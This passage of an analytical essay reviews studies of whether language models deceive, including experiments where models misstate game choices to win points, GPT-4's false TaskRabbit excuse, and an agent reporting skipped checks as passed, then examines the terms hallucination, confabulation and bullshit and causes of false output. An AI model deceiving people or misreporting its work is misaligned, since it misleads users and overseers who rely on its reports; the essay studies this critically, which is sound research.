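ρ = log(share right on complete chains ÷ share right on broken chains)

A model that gets 90% of the complete chains right but only 60% of the broken ones scores ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. A positive score means that the model tends to invent links, and a negative score means that it tends to deny links that exist. Wu and colleagues also ask each question in reverse ("cannot contact") and average the results, to cancel out any preference for the word "yes".

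The "deceptive behaviour score" measures how often the model incorrectly answers a long question about a broken chain but then correctly answers a shorter question about the same gap. Wu and colleagues treat the answer to the shorter question as what the model believes, and the answer to the longer one as what it chose to say.

Both scores generally rose as the lists got longer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, the behaviour score began to rise at about 20 people. Models that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the other. Wu and colleagues accept that neither score alone is enough to show deception, because a consistent bias could be an honest mistake and an inconsistency could be a guess. But they take high scores on both to be strong evidence of deception.

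A simpler explanation is that the model loses track of long lists and then assumes that any two people in them are probably connected. Such a model would do well on complete chains and badly on broken ones, which would give it a high intention score. It would still answer the shorter question correctly, which would give it a high behaviour score. Both scores would rise as the lists got longer, because the model would lose track more often. A pupil who gets short sums right but always errs in the same direction on long ones isn't lying. The study shows that models make systematic mistakes on harder problems, but it gives little reason to call those mistakes deception.

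Taylor and Bergen's experiment is more convincing, because the model could benefit from its falsehoods. They had 18 models play simple games for points. In Matching Pennies, each player picks A or B. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the model wins if they match and has already picked A. It can then send the other player a message. If it says it picked B, an opponent who believes it will pick A, and the model will win. The prompt does not mention deception.

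All of the models misstated their choices in at least some conditions. The rate was never much above half, which is what a model would get by choosing its messages at random, so the rate alone shows little. The stronger evidence comes from changing the game:

- **No points at stake:** 11 of the 18 models misstated their choice significantly more often in Matching Pennies than in a game where every outcome was worth nothing.
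- **Message too late to matter:** 11 models did so more often when the other player had yet to choose than when that player had already chosen.
- **A reminder that lying is wrong:** this significantly reduced false messages in eight models. It stopped them completely in GPT-4 Turbo, while Llama 3 70B went on making them fairly often.

Versions of a model trained to reason also misstated their choices more than the ordinary versions, though the training differed in other ways too.

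The experiment uses sensitivity to benefit as a stand-in for intention. Having the model send its message after the other player has chosen is close to Ward's test, because it shows what the model does when the message can't affect the outcome. Seven of the 18 models showed no significant difference between sending the message before and after the choice, and some of those that did, such as GPT-4 Turbo, are several generations old. But if a model sends fewer false messages when they can't benefit it, it's hard to describe all its false messages as random errors.

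It is less clear whether these messages are lies. They are lies on the traditional definition if the model intends to fool its opponent. They may not be lies on Carson's definition, because players in a competitive game, like hardened negotiators, may not expect each other to tell the truth. The prompt didn't specify what the players should expect.

### Whether ordinary people say that a robot can lie

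Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, tested how people who aren't philosophers use the word "lie". He gave 333 Americans a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist. Ken knows that the manager does paperwork in her office on Monday afternoons and doesn't want to be disturbed. When a guest asks to speak to her one Monday afternoon, Ken thinks she is in her office but says she isn't in the hotel. In one version Ken is a human employee, and in the other he is an advanced robot that can make its own decisions.

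When the statement was false, 92% of participants said Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. Other participants read that the manager had just gone out without Ken's knowledge, which made his statement true. In that version, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So most participants agreed with the traditional definition that a true statement can be a lie. In every version, roughly three in four or more said Ken intended to deceive, though when the statement was true they were somewhat more willing to say this of the human than of the robot. They blamed the robot about as much as the human.

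People evidently don't think that only humans can lie. But Kneer told readers that Ken "knows" where the manager normally is and "thinks" that she is there now, so they didn't have to decide whether a robot can have beliefs. The result is about a robot that has beliefs and makes its own decisions. People might not call a chatbot's false answer a lie if they had to work out for themselves what it believed.

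People also distinguish between kinds of robot deception. In a later study, researchers asked 498 people about a robot that lied about the world, one that concealed an ability or internal state it had, and one that seemed to have an ability or state it lacked. According to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, participants found concealment the most deceptive and approved of it least. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024) reports that participants accepted a lie told to spare someone pain. A developer who tested only for false statements could therefore miss concealment, which people mind more.

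### Ape language, schemes and functional definitions

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI "scheming" (secretly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend) risks repeating the mistakes of 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Some of those researchers were too quick to see human abilities in what the apes did. The paper warns against attributing human traits too readily, relying on anecdotes, and doing experiments without a clear theory of what they are meant to show.

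For example, without comparable cases in which GPT-4's false excuse to a TaskRabbit worker about its eyesight would have served no purpose, we can't tell how far the falsehood depended on its usefulness. The excuse and the reasoning GPT-4 wrote before it can be read naturally as a plan to deceive, but the written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that some researchers treat such reasoning as a sign of a model's beliefs and intentions, and says it remains uncertain whether it reflects real intentions.

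Taylor and Bergen cite Summerfield and colleagues' criticism of anecdotal evidence. To avoid this problem, they published their predictions in advance and compared games that differed in only a few details. They say their results don't bear on whether models scheme intentionally or consciously. In their view, a system can deceive strategically without any mental life beyond pursuing goals, which for a language model means following instructions.

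This is a good reply as far as safety is concerned. A company that wants to stop its sales system from misleading customers needs to know when the system says false things, whether it says them more often when they help make a sale, and what reduces them. The company can find this out without first deciding whether the system has intentions, which it might never be able to settle.

A functional definition still has to distinguish deception from other causes of false statements. Counting a listener's false beliefs doesn't distinguish it from error, and Wu's two scores may not distinguish it from losing track of a list. *AI Deception* adds that a basic functional definition works well for a single bluff but less well for deception that continues over time and adapts to several audiences. Studying that kind of deception would require testing whether the system keeps track of what each audience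 believes, which comes close to testing for intentions, at least in a functional sense.

The word "lie" also carries an accusation that safety work doesn't need. An engineer can start fixing an agent once she knows that it reported skipped checks as passed, and did so more often when this raised its score. Calling the report a lie adds a claim about what the agent believed and either intended or guaranteed. So far, experiments have tested belief much better than intention or guarantee.

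## Hallucination, confabulation and bullshit as names for false output

A false answer needn't be a lie. If BOT had told Alice that Tanzania is south of Rwanda because much of its training text contained the same mistake, it wouldn't have lied to her on any of the usual definitions. People mostly call such an answer a hallucination, though some prefer "confabulation" or "bullshit". All three words come from descriptions of people, and they compare the system to someone who sees things that aren't there, someone with false memories, or someone who doesn't care whether what he says is true.

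### Hallucination, from pictures to chat

In AI, "hallucination" first referred to something useful. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of how researchers use the term, traces one of its early uses to computer vision in 2000. Programs that sharpen small, blurry photos or fill in damaged parts of pictures are meant to make up plausible detail that the image doesn't contain.

By 2017 researchers were describing how machine translation systems sometimes produced fluent sentences unrelated to the text they were translating, a fault now called hallucination. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik, 2024) quotes a common definition of hallucination as output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. One of the paper's examples is a Spanish sentence about a boy who jumps over a creek. If the English translation calls it a large creek, the system has hallucinated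 even if the creek really was large, because the Spanish doesn't mention its size.

People who ask a chat system a question usually give it no source text to be faithful to, and "hallucination" came to cover false statements in general. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) quote OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which still mentions sources but uses "untruthful" where the older definition has "unfaithful". OpenAI uses the term while acknowledging in a footnote that it may suggest human qualities. By 2023 the term was appearing in New York Times headlines.

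The word "hallucination" now covers a wide range of false output, including errors that a teacher would call a slip if a pupil made them. Berberette and colleagues illustrate the term with a calculus question. They asked ChatGPT for two times the derivative of 3x², which is 12x, and it answered 12.

### Perception and illness

People hallucinate when they have a perceptual experience with nothing there to cause it. Pantsar and Fabry object to using the word for chatbots' false output because there is no evidence that chatbots have perceptual experiences. They add that the word describes the wrong kind of process even as a comparison, since hallucinating happens in perception, whereas producing sentences is a kind of action. That objection is weaker for a system that takes in images. If it describes a dog in a photo that shows only a kennel, the mistake is at least about an image it was given.

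The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater object to the word "hallucination" for a different reason. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they discuss Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating in front of him because his eyes, which normally show him what is there, have malfunctioned. ChatGPT has not malfunctioned in that sense when it prints something false, because it is predicting a likely continuation, just as it does when its answer is right.

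A language model produces true and false output by roughly the same process, which is a good reason not to imagine that it occasionally enters a special hallucinating state. It still makes sense to have a name for the failures, just as we call some of an archer's shots misses even if she shoots the same way every time. The process is only roughly the same because researchers have trained probes that predict, from a model's activations before it starts to answer, whether the answer will be right.

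The other common objection is that the word describes a symptom of illness. Hallucinations can occur in schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease or Alzheimer's disease, although people without any disorder also have them, for instance after a bereavement. Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo, whom Pantsar and Fabry cite, called the metaphor "highly stigmatizing" in 2023. It does seem unkind to name a product's mistakes after a frightening symptom, but it would take evidence to show that this makes anyone think worse of patients.

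### Confabulation in people

In medicine, to confabulate is to produce a false memory without intending to deceive. A patient with severe memory loss who is asked what he did yesterday might describe a day at the office, although he has been in hospital for a month. Confabulation is nicknamed "honest lying" because the patient believes the untrue things he says. In a case like this, the question prompts the story, even though the patient has no memory of the day.

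Pantsar and Fabry list several conditions in which people confabulate, including dementia, Capgras syndrome (believing that a double has replaced someone they know well) and Anton's syndrome (being blind but insisting that they can see). Young children also confabulate, as do adults under hypnosis and healthy participants in experiments on how people make decisions. For example, someone who picks one of several identical shirts without knowing why may give a plausible reason, such as that it was better made.

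The shirt case involves no false memory of an event, so it is unclear how broadly the word "confabulation" should apply. Lisa Bortolotti and Rochelle Cox wrote in 2009 that people typically confabulate when they tell an inaccurate or badly supported story, which they believe and may defend against objections. They also reported complaints that this definition was too vague. The philosopher Sarah Robins defines confabulation more narrowly, for memory alone. She says someone confabulates when what he seems to remember has no connection with anything in his past except perhaps a coincidental resemblance, so a confabulated memory could happen to be right.

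### The case for and against the word in AI

Supporters of "confabulation" prefer it to "hallucination" for three reasons, according to *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024). The word doesn't imply that a model perceives anything. It is more considerate towards people with mental illness, and it signals that the output isn't malicious. It also describes something healthy people do when they reconstruct their memories and get details wrong. The journalist Benj Edwards, who argued for the word in Ars Technica in 2023, thought it captured the way a chatbot fills a gap with something plausible.

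The second reason is only partly convincing, since confabulation is a symptom too. The term may sound more neutral only because fewer people have heard of it.

Sui and colleagues go further and argue that confabulation in models can be valuable, because people also use stories to make sense of things. They trained a classifier to judge how much a text resembles a story, on a scale from 0 to 1, and applied it to three existing collections of replies from conversations:

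| Collection | Who wrote the hallucinated replies | Average score, hallucinated | Average score, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Sui and colleagues found that the hallucinated replies were more like stories in every collection. But the difference was smallest in the collection where ChatGPT wrote them, and people wrote the ones in FaithDial. So the results may show more about how people embellish their answers than about how models do. Replies that resembled stories were also more coherent, but the relationship was very weak (a pseudo-R² of 0.004, where 0 means no relationship).

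One objection to "confabulation" is that it still presupposes memory and belief. Pantsar and Fabry point out that patients confabulate about their own lives, and a chatbot has no personal past to remember or misremember. A model does store information and can fail to recall it, as a supporter of the word could reply, but "filling a gap" is often the wrong description of its errors. When Gemma 2 got the maker of the Volvo B58 wrong, a probe could still pick out the right answers from its activations, so there was no simple gap to fill.

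The term "confabulation" may not fit language models, because a patient who confabulates honestly believes his own false story, and whether a model believes anything is unsettled. The term also implies that the speaker didn't intend to deceive. If an agent skips the checks on a map and reports that the map passed them, it has made a confident false statement, and possibly a deceptive one. Calling that report confabulation assumes, without investigation, that it wasn't deceptive.

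Researchers don't agree on what "confabulation" means for models. Berberette and colleagues, who want to replace "hallucination" with six terms from psychology, define confabulation in a model as confident but misleading output that it generates while intending to fulfill the user's request accurately. This definition attributes an intention to the model, although people chose the word partly to avoid doing that. Sui and colleagues mention other researchers who use it for a mismatch between the confidence of a model's answer and what a probe shows about the answer's truth. Such a mismatch sounds more like lying than an honest mistake.

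### An official definition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has adopted the term "confabulation". Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists confabulation among twelve risks from generative AI and defines it as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. The term also covers output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier output in the same conversation. NIST treats all of this as a natural result of generating text from the statistics of the training data.

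NIST gives "hallucinations" and "fabrications" as colloquial names for what it calls "confabulation". A footnote reports complaints that the colloquial names attribute human characteristics to software. It doesn't mention that "confabulation" comes from psychiatry and is open to the same complaint.

However, NIST's definition doesn't mention memory, belief or intention, so "confabulation" is best read here as a technical term with a stipulated meaning. Read that way, it avoids most of the objections above, but it has some odd results. A false answer that begins "I'm not sure, but" may not be a confabulation, because the system didn't state it confidently, while the false report from the agent that skipped its checks is one. Readers who know the medical meaning would expect neither result, and others will need the term explained. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative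 AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains it by saying that people commonly call such outputs hallucinations.

### Frankfurt's bullshitter

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave "bullshit" a precise meaning in a 1986 essay, which became a short book in 2005. In passages reprinted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he compares the bullshitter with the liar. Both pretend to be trying to tell the truth. The liar hides that he wants to lead people away from the truth, and to do that he has to keep in mind what he thinks is true. The bullshitter hides that he doesn't much care whether what he says is true. Bullshit doesn't have to be false. A student who hasn't done the reading but wants to sound as though he has will say whatever seems likely to impress, and some of it may be true.

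Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied Frankfurt's account of bullshit to ChatGPT in 2024. Frankfurt says that bullshitters are indifferent to the truth and try to mislead people about what they are up to, but Hicks and colleagues noticed that some of his own examples fit only the first part. When Fania Pascal told her friend Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over, she presumably wasn't trying to deceive him about how much she knew about such dogs. They therefore call it soft bullshit when a speaker is indifferent to the truth but isn't trying to mislead anyone about that, and hard bullshit when the speaker also intends to mislead people about his aims.

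Hicks, Humphries and Slater are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, because it isn't concerned with truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, these must come from its design, which they say aims at convincing text rather than accurate text.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" acknowledges that a rock isn't concerned with truth either, and nobody calls rocks bullshitters. It answers that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences that look like attempts to state facts. But a calculator also displays what look like statements of fact, and it is no more concerned with truth than a rock is. It would be strange to call 7 × 8 = 56 bullshit. The obvious difference is that engineers built the calculator to give correct answers. If that is why the calculator's output isn't bullshit, then soft bullshit depends on what a system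 was made to do, and it matters a great deal whether developers train chat systems to be accurate.

### Whether true output is bullshit too

Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when its output is true, because it produces true and false sentences in the same way. Frankfurt's account allows bullshit to be true. A student who bluffs about a book he hasn't read is still bullshitting if he happens to guess the plot correctly.

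"Bullshit" therefore can't replace "hallucination" as a name for chatbots' mistakes. People want a word that applies to the wrong answer, "Tanzania", and not to the right one, "Burundi", but on this view both answers are bullshit. Calling them both bullshit may still be a fair warning about how to treat chatbots.

The claim is also doubtful in itself. The student's guess was right by luck, since he would have said the same thing if the plot had been different. BOT's answer about Burundi isn't lucky in that way, because it depends, through the training text, on where Burundi really is. Hicks and colleagues grant that ChatGPT sometimes tracks the truth, but only "indirectly, and incidentally". Most of what Bob knows about central Africa is also indirect, and it seems wrong to call his knowledge incidental for that reason.

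The word "bullshit" fits other output better. In 2023 a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing court cases that did not exist. No fact about any court guided those citations, which only looked like real ones. If "bullshit" applies to them and not to "Burundi", it marks a real difference between outputs, though not the one Hicks and colleagues intended.

### Whether training for accuracy is concern for truth

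Pantsar and Fabry describe the human feedback that goes into ChatGPT as having three aims: factual accuracy, good language and avoiding harm. Hicks and colleagues could reply that no amount of feedback will make a program care about anything. If caring requires feeling, they are right, at least as long as these systems feel nothing. But then their argument would also apply to calculators, and they didn't need to discuss what ChatGPT was designed to do.

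If concern for truth can be a matter of function, whether a model has it depends on what training rewards. If human raters choose the better of two answers without checking either, training will favour answers that look right to them, including confident ones with impressive detail. This comes close to training the model to bullshit. ChatGPT's warm praise for essays it hadn't retrieved is what one would expect from such training. If a program instead checks each answer against the correct one, an answer that only looks right earns nothing, and training favours accuracy over persuasiveness whenever the two conflict.

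One could look for such conflicts in a finished system by checking whether it answers "I don't know" when a made-up answer would please the user more, and whether it reports the error when a lookup shows that its previous answer was wrong. A system that reliably did both would be a poor example of indifference to truth, whatever was or wasn't going on in its mind. Present systems do these things to varying degrees, so a single verdict on all chatbots is unlikely to be right.

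### Whether the hard kind brings intentions back

Hicks and colleagues are more tentative about hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead. They doubt that ChatGPT has intentions the way humans do. But they think its main function is to imitate human speech, and that this amounts to making readers believe they are dealing with something that has beliefs and aims. They suggest treating this function as an intention, or taking Dennett's intentional stance and ascribing an intention to ChatGPT.

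Pantsar and Fabry raise two objections to this. First, the definition of hard bullshit requires the speaker to *have* an intention, so it isn't enough that observers find it convenient to ascribe one. Second, if the intention belongs to OpenAI's developers, then ChatGPT isn't bullshitting, and in any case there is no evidence that the developers set out to deceive anyone about this. Interpretationists, who think such ascription can be enough, would reject the first objection, but Hicks and colleagues don't commit themselves to interpretationism, so they can't rely on that answer.

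If the way developers shaped ChatGPT can give it something like an intention to seem human, as Hicks and colleagues suggest, then training it for accuracy can give it something like an intention to be accurate. They can't count only the function that supports their conclusion. They could say that imitation is the stronger of the two, but that is a claim about how a particular system behaves, and someone would have to test it.

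Some readers of the Language Log post thought that a program without motives can't bullshit. Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote it, agreed that the program has no motives and suggested "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy". This description fits a student who hands in a generated essay without caring whether it is true, since the student is the bullshitter and ChatGPT is the tool, but it doesn't fit Alice, who wants to know where Burundi is and isn't trying to fool anyone. Another reader proposed that people in her position deceive themselves about what the program is doing. That may happen, but someone who knows how a chat system works can still get a false answer from it.

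### Whether all three comparisons fail

Pantsar and Fabry conclude that none of the three words helps anyone understand chatbot mistakes. They rely on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory of metaphor, in which people use something familiar to understand something else. When we say we are "a little rusty today", we use what we know about machines to describe a mind. Pantsar and Fabry identify three ways this can go wrong. The two things may not be similar enough, as in "snakes are just big worms", which ignores the fact that snakes can be deadly. Their parts may not correspond, as in "mathematics is poetry". Or the supposedly familiar thing may itself be obscure, as in "life is hell".

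They fault all three words because chatbots don't perceive, don't remember a personal past and have no agenda. They also fault "hallucination" because perceiving differs from acting. Their last criticism is that researchers can't agree on how to define "hallucination" or "confabulation".

The charge of obscurity would also rule out useful metaphors. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but "computer virus" is still a helpful name because everyone knows that viruses spread by copying themselves. A metaphor needs only the part of the meaning that people share. The charge about similarity has a related problem, since Pantsar and Fabry count "feeling rusty" as a successful metaphor even though people contain no rusting parts. So a difference between people and chatbots doesn't ruin a comparison unless it misleads someone about the point at issue.

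Their better argument is that such differences do mislead people here. Nobody thinks a thermostat really wants anything, but many users are unsure about chatbots and may not realise that "ChatGPT hallucinates" is a metaphor. The words also suggest different remedies. "Hallucination" suggests giving the system better inputs, and "confabulation" suggests filling gaps in its memory. Either could be the wrong remedy for a system that was rewarded in training for sounding sure. Experiments can test whether readers actually draw these conclusions.

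### What a plain word loses

Pantsar and Fabry prefer to call false output "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong". They are wary of "error", because programmers use it for a flaw in the software, and a language model can give a false answer while the software works as designed. The confusion is easy to avoid by saying that the answer, not the program, contains an error.

Plain words like "inaccurate" and "error" do lose something, because they don't convey detailed, fluent invention. When Berberette and colleagues asked Llama 2 for a source for its description of detritivores (animals that eat dead matter), it cited and summarised a paper that doesn't exist. "Inaccurate" would apply equally to a real paper cited with the wrong date, which a reader could still find. People adopted "hallucination" because they wanted a word for this kind of invention.

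The word "fabrication" has a drawback, because to fabricate evidence is to make it up on purpose. NIST's footnote lists it among the words that attribute human characteristics to software. The drawback mostly goes away if the word describes the text instead of the system. "Llama fabricated a source" sounds like an accusation, but anyone with a library catalogue can check the statement "the source is made up", which leaves open how that happened.

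"False" and "wrong" also don't cover output that is true but has no basis. A summary of a patient's notes might mention an allergy that the notes don't record. Even if the patient turns out to have the allergy, the doctor still needs to know that the system added it. "Unsupported" is the plain word for such output, and unlike "hallucination", it requires the writer to say what should have supported the output.

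## The causes of false output and a precise term for each

Calling an answer false doesn't explain the error. If BOT tells Alice that Tanzania is south of Rwanda, its training text may have contained little about the region, or the software may have drawn an unlikely token even though the model gave "Burundi" a probability of 90%. Letting BOT search the web would help in the first case, and lowering the temperature would be enough in the second.

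Researchers have mostly tried to explain why models produce false output in general. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists three explanations: how developers train and score models, a mathematical limit on what any program can get right, and training on human raters' preferences. Fixing a particular false answer requires a more exact diagnosis.

### Facts that are rare in the training text

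Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Nobody can work out a birthday from other facts, so a model can get it only from text that states it. Kalai and colleagues show that training for prediction leads to errors about such facts even if everything in the training text is true. They start from an easier task, judging whether a given statement is right. Any language model can do this if we count it as saying "right" whenever it gives the statement more than a certain probability. They prove that

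error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false. The misjudgement rate is the share of statements it misjudges in a test where half are valid and half are random errors. V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, V/E is only 1/364, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information about the dates will misjudge about half of the statements, so if δ is small, nearly every date it generates will be wrong.

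Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how often a model is in this position. Suppose someone reads ten statements about birthdays. Five are about Einstein, two are about Marie Curie, and three are about private people who are each mentioned once. Turing estimated the chance that the next statement will be about someone new as the share of statements whose subject appeared only once, which here is 30%. A base model that imitates the text will state birthdays for unfamiliar people at roughly the same rate, and it will have no basis for the dates.

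The exact result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training statements whose subject no other statement covers, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of statements. If s is 20%, m is 364 and N is a billion, the model's error rate must be at least 18.9% minus δ. For the capitals of countries, s is about zero, so the formula sets no minimum error rate, and models rarely get capitals wrong.

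Training for prediction keeps δ small in base models, but a chat system doesn't have to stay calibrated in this sense. It could answer "I don't know" every time and never say anything false. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable, pointing out that a program with a database and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions correctly and decline all others. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input. But that proof counts any mismatch with the right answer as a hallucination, presumably including "I don't know". If so, the two results are compatible, and Alice should care more about the one that treats declining as acceptable.

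Two other causes of false output can look like a missing fact. The first is errors in the training text. The proof assumes there are none, but real training text has many, and a model may repeat one. The second is that the model may be badly suited to the task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. As with "strawberry", the model receives tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts the Ds reliably.

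### Facts that a model encodes but does not recall

When Gemma 2 got the maker of the Volvo B58 wrong, its activations still separated the right answers from the wrong ones. Training it on more text about buses might not have helped, because the failure came between storing the information and producing the answer.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signals inside models that affect this step. They asked small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. One direction was active almost only for known names, such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. Another was active for unknown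 or altered names, such as "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*. The same two directions distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories.

The researchers then strengthened each of these signals in the chat version of the smallest model. Strengthening the signal for unfamiliar names made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. Strengthening the signal for familiar names made it decline slightly less often. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

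The signals also affect recall. Certain attention heads retrieve facts about a name that appeared earlier in the text, and they attend less to the name when the signal for unfamiliar names is strong. If that signal came on by mistake, it could presumably keep a model from recalling a fact it had stored.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their account, the model declines to answer by default, and signals for familiar names switch off this refusal. This suggests how some invented answers arise. If a researcher's name appeared often in a model's training data but the model stored little about her work, the name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal, and the model may then make up a title when asked for one of her papers.

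A model can fail to recall something and still be certain of its answer. In 2025, Adi Simhi and colleagues found that models sometimes gave wrong answers with high certainty to questions they could answer correctly, after a change to the prompt that should have made no difference. A system that flags only uncertain answers will miss these errors.

Asking a question again in other words can reveal a recall failure. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) retested trivia questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had got wrong, using up to 30 rewordings, several instructions and five decoding settings, without adding any hints. If any combination produced the right answer, they called the original error a **semantic illusion**. If none did, and the model never expressed uncertainty, they called it a **confabulation**. The labels changed little after about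 ten rewordings.

About 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. Seven methods that look for uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that gave the model outside information corrected about 20% of the confabulations. That is still low, probably because they often didn't add the information that was missing.

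I doubt that every semantic illusion is a recall failure. In the typical case, Gemma gave the right answer to only 17% of the rewordings, and Llama to 13%. A model that picked at random from ten countries each time would have a 96% chance of being right at least once in 30 attempts. Kim and colleagues would then classify its original error as a semantic illusion, although it had nothing to recall. A stricter test would require the model to give the right answer clearly more often than it would by guessing.

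### False premises

Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model when Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player, was born. The model normally declined to answer, but it invented an answer when they strengthened the signal for familiar names. People who ask when a player was born nearly always mean a real player, so in most text the question is likely to be followed by a date.

The question about Moses and the Ark is different, because people who answer "two" usually know that the story is about Noah. They miss the wrong name because the rest of the question fits. Kim and colleagues took the term "semantic illusion" from research on this question.

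One can tell the two cases apart by asking about the premise separately. If a model says that Moses did not take the animals onto the Ark but still answers "two" to the original question, it has accepted a premise that it could have rejected. If it says that he did, the more likely cause is a missing fact or an error in the training text. The test isn't fully reliable, because a model may be biased towards answering "yes". Ferrando and colleagues found that Gemma leaned towards "yes" when they asked whether it was sure it knew a name, even if it had got everything about that name wrong.

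Assistant training may make this worse. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* reports that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, and correcting a premise is a form of disagreement.

### Departures from a supplied document

Suppose Alice gives a chat system a novel in which Uganda lies south of Rwanda. She asks which country is south of Rwanda in the book, and the system answers "Burundi". That is true of the real world but wrong about the book. Lin distinguishes the memory in a model's weights from the text in its current input, and here the system answered from its weights when it should have used the input.

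*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) treats answers that ignore a supplied document as a separate type of hallucination and proposes a way to detect some cases without looking inside the model. A separate program turns the question, the document and the answer into vectors, which point in similar directions when the texts have similar wording and topics. Marín divides the angle between answer and question by the angle between answer and document. A ratio below 1 means the answer is closer to the question, which suggests the model ignored the document.

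On 10,000 examples, the ratio averaged 1.18 for supported answers and 0.91 for hallucinated ones. It was higher for a supported answer than for a hallucinated one about 80% of the time. But ChatGPT had written the hallucinated answers on request, and Marín warns that such text carries traces of the instruction. The method also can't detect an answer that copies the document closely but changes one number. Similarly, Marín says that "Sydney" and "Canberra" fit a question about the capital of Australia equally well, and the vectors don't show which is correct.

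Looking for a passage in the document that supports each claim is slower but more reliable. It also catches unsupported additions that happen to be true.

### Unlikely continuations and semantic entropy

Even when a model gives the right answer a high probability, the random draw can produce a wrong one, and the risk grows with the length of the answer. Suppose a biography contains 50 facts and each has a 98% chance of coming out right. There is then a 64% chance of at least one error. The wrong fact becomes part of the text that the model continues. Kim and colleagues describe how models build on the mistake to keep the text coherent instead of going back to correct it.

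A user can test whether random sampling caused an error by running the question again with the software set to always choose the most probable token. If the error goes away, sampling was probably the cause. Someone who can see the probabilities can check directly whether the model gave the right answer the highest probability.

For short factual answers, the random draw may matter less than one would expect. In one of Kim and colleagues' comparisons, Llama gave exactly the same response in only 34% of cases when they varied the conditions, but the classification of its answers agreed in 85%. Much of the randomness evidently changed the wording but not whether the answer was right.

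A useful measure has to ignore such differences in wording. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced one in 2023 called **semantic entropy**, and Farquhar and colleagues built on it in 2024. They sample several answers to the same question and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. They then calculate how spread out the groups are:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose BOT answers Alice's question ten times:

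| Meaning of the answer | Number of answers | Share | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | 6 | 60% | 0.31 |
| Tanzania | 3 | 30% | 0.36 |
| Uganda | 1 | 10% | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is about 0.90. It would be zero if all ten answers meant the same thing, and 2.30 if each meant something different. A measure that compared only wording would give 2.30 here if all ten answers were worded differently, even though six of them agree.

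Marín reports that semantic entropy distinguishes correct from hallucinated answers with an AUROC of 0.79, but it needs 5 to 20 samples per question. Like other measures of consistency, it misses errors that a model makes every time.

Semantic entropy detects instability, which can come from a missing fact as well as from sampling, so a high value doesn't show that the software made an unlucky draw. DeepSeek gave three different birthdays, and there was probably no good answer for it to draw.

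### Conflicting definitions of "confabulation"

Two papers co-written by Yarin Gal use "confabulation" differently. Farquhar and colleagues use it for a wrong answer that is arbitrary, meaning it changes with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. Kim and colleagues use it for an answer that stays wrong however they vary the wording, instructions or sampling.

The definitions don't conflict in every case, because an answer can change each time and never be right:

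| What happens when someone keeps asking | Confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues? | Confabulation for Kim and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer every time | No | Yes |
| Different answers, none of them right | Yes | Yes |
| Different answers, some of them right | Yes | No, a semantic illusion |

(The table assumes that the model never says it is unsure.)

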